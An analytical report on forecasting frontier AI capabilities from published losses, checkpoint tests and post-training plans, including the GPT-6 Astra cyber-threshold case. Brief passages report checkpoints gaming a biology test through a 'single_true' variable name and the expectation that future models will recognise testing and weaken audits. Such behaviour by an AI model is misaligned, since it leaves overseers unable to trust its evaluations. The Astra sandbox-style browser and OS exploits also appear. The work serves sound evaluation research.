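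### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) from GPT-3.5 onwards, alongside an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted the leading companies to agree on limits to development based partly on a model's loss. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the timing was partly a response to the news that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

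The table lists the losses that Pachocki connects with particular abilities. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of $L$ means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability (geometric mean) of $e^{-L}$.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
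| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Models below 0.8 | under 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further new abilities, which he can't name |

The increase from 40% to 47% compounds with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million ($e^{15}$) times as probable. Much of that gain may come from trivial choices, such as guessing what a programmer called a variable. Still, it gives some idea of how small improvements in loss could bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour, as the GPT-4.5 team reported in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

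Hindustan Times describes the evaluation set as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Private code has an advantage over web pages because copies of it are less likely to be in the training data. Pachocki chose this set because OpenAI now relies on its results most to judge pretraining. He concedes that it would be unfair to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their training data make their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability.

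Code is also a narrow base for a threshold forecast. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised reporting loss on a single body of held-out text, because it mixes many domains, and built a benchmark that measures loss on hundreds of domains separately. An analyst can probably learn something about a model's ability to find security holes from its loss on a software company's code, but much less about its ability in biology, particularly if the developer has filtered its data.

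### Four limits and an uneven curve

Pachocki himself lists four problems with the metric. Developers use different evaluation sets and train on different data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out advances after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which has made models far more capable without lowering their loss. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because nobody knows how much of the text is unpredictable in principle.

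The unknown floor makes it hard to say when a model will reach the 0.68 to 0.70 window. With an exponent of 0.05, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes this much more effective compute:

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute | Time at fifteenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 times | 9 months |
| 0.4 | 75 times | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 530 times | 28 months |

The fifteenfold growth figure multiplies the fivefold trend in compute by the lowest efficiency estimate, threefold a year. In a real fit, a higher floor would come with a larger exponent, so the true spread should be smaller. OpenAI knows its compute plans and can fit the floor and exponent to its own trial runs, while outsiders have only 13 points on a graph.

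Zvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and the next internal model's is lower still. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

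Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi, who reports this concern, doubts it but accepts that it is possible, and says OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Chance alone needn't distort comparisons much on a small dataset, because every model is tested on the same text. Systematic effects are harder to rule out. For instance, if the held-out data contains code written by OpenAI's own models, later models trained on similar output would predict it better without being more capable in general.

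A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text becomes. Lambert points out in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. OpenAI moved from the cl100k tokenizer, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, which OpenAI says it used for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

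Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the switch to the o200k tokenizer. If it doesn't, GPT-4's published loss of 0.91 is too low to compare directly with the later models' losses, and the flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 hides some real progress. Suppose o200k cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the whole text as well as GPT-4 then has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss is $0.91/0.95$, or about 0.96. The switch can't explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

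Dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the text removes this problem:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}.$$

The number of bytes is the same whichever tokenizer a company uses.

### Microsoft's comparable figure

Microsoft soon published the loss of its own model, MAI-2 Base. In a statement that Zvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the model has a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's evaluation set, with permission, and the same tokenizer, so the two numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte in future.

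Anthropic has published no such number. Nathan Calvin, also quoted by Zvi, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains one, though he says he has no private information. Zvi thinks securities law may be part of the reason Anthropic has not published one, since the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

The Microsoft model shows how much a loss figure adds to what an outsider can already work out. Microsoft disclosed more about this run than most companies do. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token, and that pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each chip can do $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in 8-bit,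 the hardware formula gives $4 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the usual utilisation.

An analyst with those figures would still have to guess how efficiently Microsoft used the compute. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that its pretraining is between 4 and 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. That threefold range, combined with the roughly threefold range in compute, makes effective compute uncertain by a factor of about ten. With a floor of 0.4 and an exponent of 0.05, the loss is then uncertain by nearly 0.05. That is a third of the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that resolved open mathematics problems, and Suleyman's one number removes nearly all of this uncertainty.

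A model's loss depends only on the product of compute and efficiency, so it doesn't reveal either one. An analyst who knows the loss can't tell whether a company trained for longer or found a better design, but this makes little difference when forecasting that model. It would matter for the next model, because an efficiency gain carries over to later runs, while the company would have to pay for a longer run again.

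### The error that everyone shares

Although OpenAI has every record that outsiders lack, its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He also says that he doesn't know what new capabilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, was blunter in a post that Zvi quotes, writing that nobody had forecast which abilities would appear at which loss.

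Buck and Anders report that GPT-4's intelligence surprised OpenAI's staff. The surprise can't have come from the model's loss, which OpenAI had forecast almost exactly.

Even the link between loss and ability in OpenAI's figures may be weaker than it looks. Zvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused them, because everything about these models has been improving over time. Each new base model also came with newer post-training. Two things that both improve every year will correlate even if neither causes the other. The loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so it can't explain much of the progress in those years.

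MAI-2 Base could provide a better test of whether loss largely determines what a model can become. If it does, Microsoft's model should come close to GPT-5.6 Sol after equally good post-training. In October, Microsoft was still post-training the model and had compared the base version only with open-weight base models, on internal tests. A large difference between the two finished products would be evidence that loss leaves out a lot, although Microsoft's post-training might just be worse.

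Other critics object to treating loss as a scale of ability at all. The 2026 forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares log-loss to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence, but not linearly. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

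How much an outsider gains from learning the loss depends on how large the shared error is. If the two parts of the outsider's error are independent, the total is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + s^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the error from not knowing the effective compute and $s$ is the shared error. Three ECI points is a reasonable figure for $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ when there is good evidence about the chips. If the analyst learns the loss to within 0.005, the same scaling law reduces it to about one point. That assumes the analyst knows the curve as well as the developer does, so it is a best case.

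| Shared error $s$ (ECI points) | Total error without the loss | Total error with the loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 38% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 18% |
| 8 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6% |

No study has measured $s$ for a frontier model, so the rows are assumptions. As a rough comparison, the typical miss in the backtests by Pimpale and colleagues fell by 17%, from 8.2 to 6.8 percentage points, when they used the models' actual general scores. That reduction is close to the middle row, though the two error figures cover different sets of models. A general score also reflects post-training, which the loss does not, so knowing only the loss should help less.

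Learning the loss improves a forecast much more when outsiders know little about the run. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ were 8 points, as it could be for a model like GPT-4 whose hardware is known only from secondhand reports, learning the loss would cut the total error in the middle row from 8.9 points to 4.1.

The shared error may also grow. Pachocki expects that models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window will more often recognise when someone is testing them, and that the main methods of auditing their behaviour will work less well. A developer could then have less reason to trust its own test results, even if it knows the loss to three decimal places. If nobody has thought to test for a new ability, neither the developer nor the outsider will have a threshold to put into the formula.

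## Unknown results from checkpoints

Loss can't show whether a model has learned a particular skill, but a developer can test a checkpoint for that skill directly. The developer gets the result well before release, and it reflects the actual model's data and design. The finished model will usually be better than the checkpoint, so the developer still has to extrapolate to produce the forecast a regulator needs. An outside analyst also has to extrapolate, but can only start from other models.

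Checkpoint scores can mislead because an early checkpoint may fail when it can't yet follow instructions, and a late one may refuse to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a pass mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, so whether it reached the pass mark depends on how the developer treats refusals. A developer can reduce this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which outsiders rarely get.

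A checkpoint can also use a shortcut. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a software variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts. An analyst who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

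### From a checkpoint to the finished model

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how early such a forecast becomes useful. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. They tested eight checkpoints of each size, leaving out some abnormal ones, on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

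A problem counted as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of solving the problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts, which makes a weak skill much easier to measure. For each $k$ they fitted

$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_k + A_k\,C^{-\alpha_k},$$

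where $C$ is the compute used up to that checkpoint and the other letters are fitted numbers. This is close to the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding scores, with a floor $E_k$ added.

They then pretended not to know the results of the largest model, which took about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and predicted them from checkpoints that used less compute. With 1 or 100 attempts per GSM8K problem, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints with about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative log of the pass rate. An error of that size puts the forecast between 47% and 54% if the true pass rate is 50%, and between 3.7% and 6.7% if it is 5%.

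A four-month run uses 1% of its compute by the second day. By then, a large model has seen very little text for its size, so it performs worse than a well-proportioned smaller model trained with the same compute. Schaeffer and colleagues derive a formula for this penalty. With the exponent they found for single attempts at GSM8K, and assuming that size and data matter equally, the day-two checkpoint performs like a well-proportioned model trained with 30% of the compute used so far. By the middle of the run, the loss of effective compute is about 3%. The developer has to correct for this when it combines results from early checkpoints of a large model with results from finished small ones.

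The team also tried predicting from model size and the number of training tokens, and from the probability that a checkpoint gave to a correct worked solution. All three approaches forecast about equally well. The fit based on worked solutions had the advantage that, on GSM8K, its fitted parameters stayed stable even when the team used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, they were stable over only a hundredfold range of compute.

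These curves assume the developer keeps the same recipe. For single attempts at GSM8K, the fitted floor is about 2, so no amount of compute would take the pass rate above $e^{-2}$, or 14%. Leading models passed that level long ago, with better data and post-training. Pythia has had no post-training, so a frontier developer would need to account for its effect separately.

### Earlier scores are worth more than average loss

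Lourie, Hu and Cho, who had found only 39% of tasks predictable from loss, later worked with two others on a more flexible method. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), they trained a small neural network to forecast a model's test scores. The network takes in the scores from the first 20% of a training run, along with the model's loss on each of 256,000 tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. They trained it on 144 runs from the public *DataDecide* models, covering six sizes and 24 bodies of text.

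They compared it with the usual approach, an S-shaped curve that predicts score from average loss, fitted separately for each task. The curve did worse even though they gave it the true average loss at every future checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Test | Always guessing the average score from the fitting data | Curve from average loss | Neural network |
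|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| All 66 tasks | – | 3.56 | 1.99 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, knowing the future loss exactly was hardly better than guessing the average. The neural network cut the overall error by 44%. About nine tenths of that gain came from using earlier scores with a more flexible method, and the rest from the losses on individual tokens. Adding the average loss to the earlier scores did not improve the network's predictions. If this holds for frontier models, an outsider would learn more about a particular skill from a few checkpoint scores than from the average losses OpenAI published in November.

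The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. Hu and colleagues also used the network to predict which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve. It worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although its training data came from models of at most 1 billion. It also worked on one model that isn't a standard transformer.

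All 66 tasks are classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers. An attack on a network takes many steps that depend on one another, and its success rate may change much more abruptly. The errors are also small partly because some scores moved little, as the first column shows. Anyone can download the same public runs and build the predictor, but an outsider can't apply it to a closed model without that model's early scores.

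### Skills that have not appeared yet

Both methods work best when checkpoints already show some sign of a skill, so they give little warning of skills that every checkpoint still lacks.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get an earlier warning. They fine-tuned weak checkpoints on examples of a task and saw that the models began to succeed at a higher loss, meaning earlier in training, than they would with ordinary prompting. More examples moved the starting point earlier still. They described performance as flat until the loss reaches some value $E$ and rising in a straight line after that:

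$$\text{score} = A\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

$L$ is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the remaining letters are fitted. The developer fine-tunes several checkpoints on different amounts of data, fits the curve, and then reduces $D$ to the few examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. The value of $E$ at that point is the loss at which the skill should appear without fine-tuning.

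They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K and two language tests, CommonsenseQA and CoLA. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored near chance (three of them were very slightly above it on GSM8K), and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, many of them well within it. How much warning this gave depended on the task:

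| Task | Compute at which the skill appeared, relative to the largest model in the earliest successful fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

For a skill that would appear at the very end of a training run, the developer could get its first warning between about 23% and 53% of the way through. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, the same compute ratios between successive models correspond to gaps of roughly three to six and a half months. The warnings weren't fully reliable. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed the 0.1 target, even though forecasts made with less compute and with more compute met it.

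A margin of 0.1 in loss may also be too wide at the frontier. In OpenAI's published losses, the gap between GPT-4 and the first models Pachocki connects with transformative cyber abilities is only slightly larger than that. The comparison is loose because the two sets of losses come from different text, but a regulator would want to know where in that gap a skill will appear.

Snell and colleagues tried the method on a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS that the largest Llama 2 model almost never solved. They predicted that the skill would appear in a Llama 2 model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the prediction because Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. They also caution that fine-tuning may help less when a task requires a model to combine many skills, as a cyberattack does.

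An outsider can repeat this work on open models but can't easily apply the result to a closed one. When the team compared two versions of the same open models that differed only in their training data, the skill appeared at different losses, even when loss was measured on the same held-out text. An outsider would need the closed model's weights to fine-tune it, and the developer would have to be willing to train a checkpoint on examples of the dangerous task.

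Later work looks for signs of a skill without changing the model. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a checkpoint an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them. They combine ten measurements, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's next token, with eight ways of deciding which tokens matter most. They use early checkpoints to forecast scores over an eighteenfold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

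The same measurements ranked 18 finished reasoning models on six difficult tests with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The correlation for loss on general web text was only 0.36. Patel and colleagues used three strong open models as the experts. For a skill that no model has, the developer would need people to write the solutions, which may be slow and, for biological weapons, dangerous in itself.

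Some of the uncertainty about timing comes from chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models across sizes and random starting points. The same skill can appear at different times during training, and some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition task that others of the same size learned. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten versions succeeded. A frontier developer normally can't afford to repeat a run ten times, so it can't tell whether a checkpoint that lacks a skill is typical or just late. Outside forecasters share this uncertainty, and disclosure by the developer wouldn't remove it.

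### Ten attempts are too few

Measurements of a skill can be very noisy, even when a checkpoint clearly has that skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a computer network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, but this apparent doubling could be noise.

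The Wilson interval gives a range for the true success rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The first row below uses the institute's results. The other two show what the same success rates would mean with more attempts. The last column combines the two intervals into a range for the improvement, by a standard method due to Newcombe.

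| Attempts with each model | Older model (30%) | Newer checkpoint (60%) | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% | −12 to 60 |
| 40 | 18–45% | 45–74% | 8 to 48 |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% | 16 to 42 |

The results of ten attempts per model are consistent with anything from no improvement to a huge one. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would come out at least three successes ahead in about 13% of such comparisons. Anyone who extended a trend line through 30% and 60% to the next checkpoint would be relying mostly on luck.

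The three successes do show that the older model can complete this attack. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one in nine chance of failing ten times in a row, and a developer that stopped there might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill. More attempts on one simulated network also can't show how the model would do on a different network.

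Sampling noise limits how much a developer gains from its checkpoint tests. Suppose that it starts with the outsider's forecast, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points as in the best backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, and then adds a checkpoint result. If the errors are independent, the new standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \left(\frac{1}{8.2^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_e^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

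where $\sigma_n$ is the sampling noise and $\sigma_e$ is the error in extrapolating to the finished model. For $\sigma_e$, an average miss of 1.99 points, as Hu's team achieved, implies about 2.5 on a bell curve. The table also gives results for 8 points, an assumed value for a harder task that takes many steps. The true success rate is 50% in every row.

| Attempts | Sampling noise $\sigma_n$ | Error bar with $\sigma_e = 2.5$ | Error bar with $\sigma_e = 8$ |
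|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Ten attempts reduce the error bar by only about a tenth. A hundred reduce it by between a quarter and nearly a half, depending on how well the developer can extrapolate. Further attempts help much less if extrapolation is the larger source of error. A developer can easily run thousands of short quizzes, but an attack that takes the model many hours is much harder to repeat, so the measurements are likely to be noisiest for the skills that matter most here.

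### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI acted on early test results for Astra and left a fairly clear public record. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

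Before August, outsiders had no official evidence about Astra itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the model in a blog post the Sunday before the announcement. In that post, OpenAI said Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens on each. This was good evidence that the model was strong, but analysts still had to guess how far that strength extended to hacking.

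On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It called the evaluations preliminary. It named no test and published no score, so outsiders learned the conclusion within about a day but couldn't examine the evidence. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

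Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The post discussed pauses and monitoring in detail but gave no new test results.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September and declared that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in the process. In tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control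 of a hardened operating system.

The system card, published two days later, gave enough detail to judge some of this. The worry about contamination was justified, because in one ExploitBench task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. In the browser test, Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success, which was against a version that lacked some production defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts gave it no ideas or directions during the research.

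| Date | What OpenAI made public | What an outside analyst could have known about Astra's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ten solved mathematics problems | Almost nothing specific |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI has worrying results, of unknown strength |
| 18 August | The evidence is still preliminary | Little more than on 7 August |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical; names and some results of tests | The threshold question is settled, on OpenAI's judgement |
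| 3 September | System card with scores and outside tests | How far Astra is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and where it still fails |

OpenAI has not said which of the September tests it had already run by 7 August. The set of recent flaws covers June to August, so the company probably finished building it after the first announcement. The expert assessments it mentioned in August may have been an early stage of the browser and operating-system work, but that is a guess.

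An analyst on 7 August therefore had to decide how much to infer from the words "cannot rule out". Suppose the analyst had given Astra a 20% chance of reaching Critical, and thought OpenAI would issue such a statement 90% of the time if the model was going to reach it and 10% of the time otherwise. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%.$$

If OpenAI is cautious enough to issue the statement half the time for models that fall short, the estimate is only 31%. These inputs are all assumptions, with little history to base them on. OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology in June 2025 and raised that rating later in the year. A forecaster inside the company could look at the test results instead of guessing how cautious the company was.

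Some of those results were strong enough that sampling noise hardly matters. On a private set of 22 challenges, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The 95% Wilson intervals, about 27–65% and 1–22%, don't overlap. But this shows only that Astra is better than the older model, not that it reaches the threshold, which is a fixed level of ability.

Outside testers also found a large improvement, but less sign that the model had crossed a threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack tasks, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with Astra. According to the system card, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

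An analyst who had only Irregular's results might reasonably have concluded that Astra was below Critical, since both ways of meeting the threshold require attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's experts had seen it succeed against a browser and an operating system, and the company judged that this, with the other evidence, was enough to meet the threshold. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability. Ordinary users can't settle the disagreement by repeating the tests, since the published benchmark results come from a version of Astra with fewer cyber restrictions than the default product.

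## Unknown post-training plans

Most of what a customer or regulator sees in a finished model depends on its post-training. The developer can plan that work in detail, and outsiders rarely see the plan. But the developer can't know from the plan how well the training will work, so it shares some of outsiders' uncertainty about post-training.

### The plan and its result

Engineers choose the fine-tuning examples and build the environments for reinforcement learning (RL). Each environment is a task with an automatic way to score attempts, such as a broken program with tests that the repaired version must pass. Engineers choose the tasks' subject areas and difficulty, and the compute budget. They also decide how much the model may write while reasoning, which tools it can use, and how many copies of it can work together as agents on one problem.

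| Decision | What the developer knows beforehand | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Their source, number and subject | Whether the model gets worse at anything else |
| RL environments | Which skills they train, and how hard they are | Whether the gains carry over to other tasks |
| RL compute | The budget | How far scores rise before they level off |
| Reasoning length | The limits in training and in use | How much longer reasoning helps on hard problems |
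| Tools and agents | Which tools, and how many copies | Whether the copies find different solutions or repeat the same mistakes |

Even someone who knows the whole plan can be wrong about the result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved and the other got worse.

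The benefit of extra agents is just as hard to predict from a plan. If each agent makes its own attempt at the same problem, extra agents help much less when a few easy problems account for most of the successes. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the Qwen base model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts but solved only 34% of the problems when it had 1,024 attempts at each. If its chance of success had been 3.8% on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them.

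RL training on mathematics raised those two figures to 9.9% and 51%. On mathematics problems, though, Cheng and colleagues more often saw the single-attempt score rise while the score with 1,024 attempts fell. An analyst therefore can't estimate the gains from RL and from repeated attempts separately and then add them.

### Gains at nearly constant loss

OpenAI's published losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from about 126 to about 154. Someone forecasting from the loss alone would have expected almost no progress and missed a gain of 28 points, which is two years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

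Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came "almost entirely" from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5 being larger. Zvi is probably right about the main cause, but crediting post-training with all 28 points would overstate its effect.

One reason is the possible tokenizer problem. If the earlier example is right, GPT-4's comparable loss is about 0.96, not 0.91. With a floor of 0.4 and an exponent of 0.05, the hidden improvement is equivalent to a roughly sixfold increase in effective compute, or two thirds of a year's growth if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. That increase would add four index points at the rate for models without reasoning (6 points a year) and nine at the recent rate. Post-training and elicitation would then account for 19 to 24 of the 28 points.

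Pretraining could also have contributed without lowering this loss, which OpenAI measures on its own code. For example, if the company added more scientific text to the data mixture, the models could have improved on science benchmarks without getting better at predicting code. No public record shows whether this happened.

There is also a limit to how precisely anyone can divide the credit between pretraining and post-training, because post-training works better on a better base model. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, which let them repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, a model's pretraining loss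 predicted its final score well. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics.

The 28 points can't be divided neatly between post-training and the base model, much as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. OpenAI could not have got the same gain by applying its 2025 methods to a much weaker model. An outsider who knows that a new base model has a much lower loss should expect the same post-training to achieve more with it.

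### Estimates in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate the size of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques of five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

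That figure is out of date for reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI's rose similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

No single number seems to have replaced the 2023 estimate. The most similar is Epoch AI's rough finding that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. Otherwise, researchers have moved from estimating the value of individual techniques to fitting curves, either to the scores that post-trained models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute or to the progress of a single RL run.

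### Scores at equal pretraining compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 post-trained models from public leaderboards and tested over 2,000 more themselves. Many of these models share a base model and differ only in their post-training.

For each benchmark, the team estimated the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute fail to beat. They described this boundary with an S-shaped curve:

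$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}},$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute and the other letters are fitted numbers. To make the curve follow the best models and not the average ones, they penalised it 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the very highest scores because some are suspicious. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. They didn't try to establish the cause, but a technique that really worked would probably have spread to other models.

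The table gives the boundary for base models that took $10^{24}$ FLOP to pretrain.

| Benchmark | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Stable over time? |
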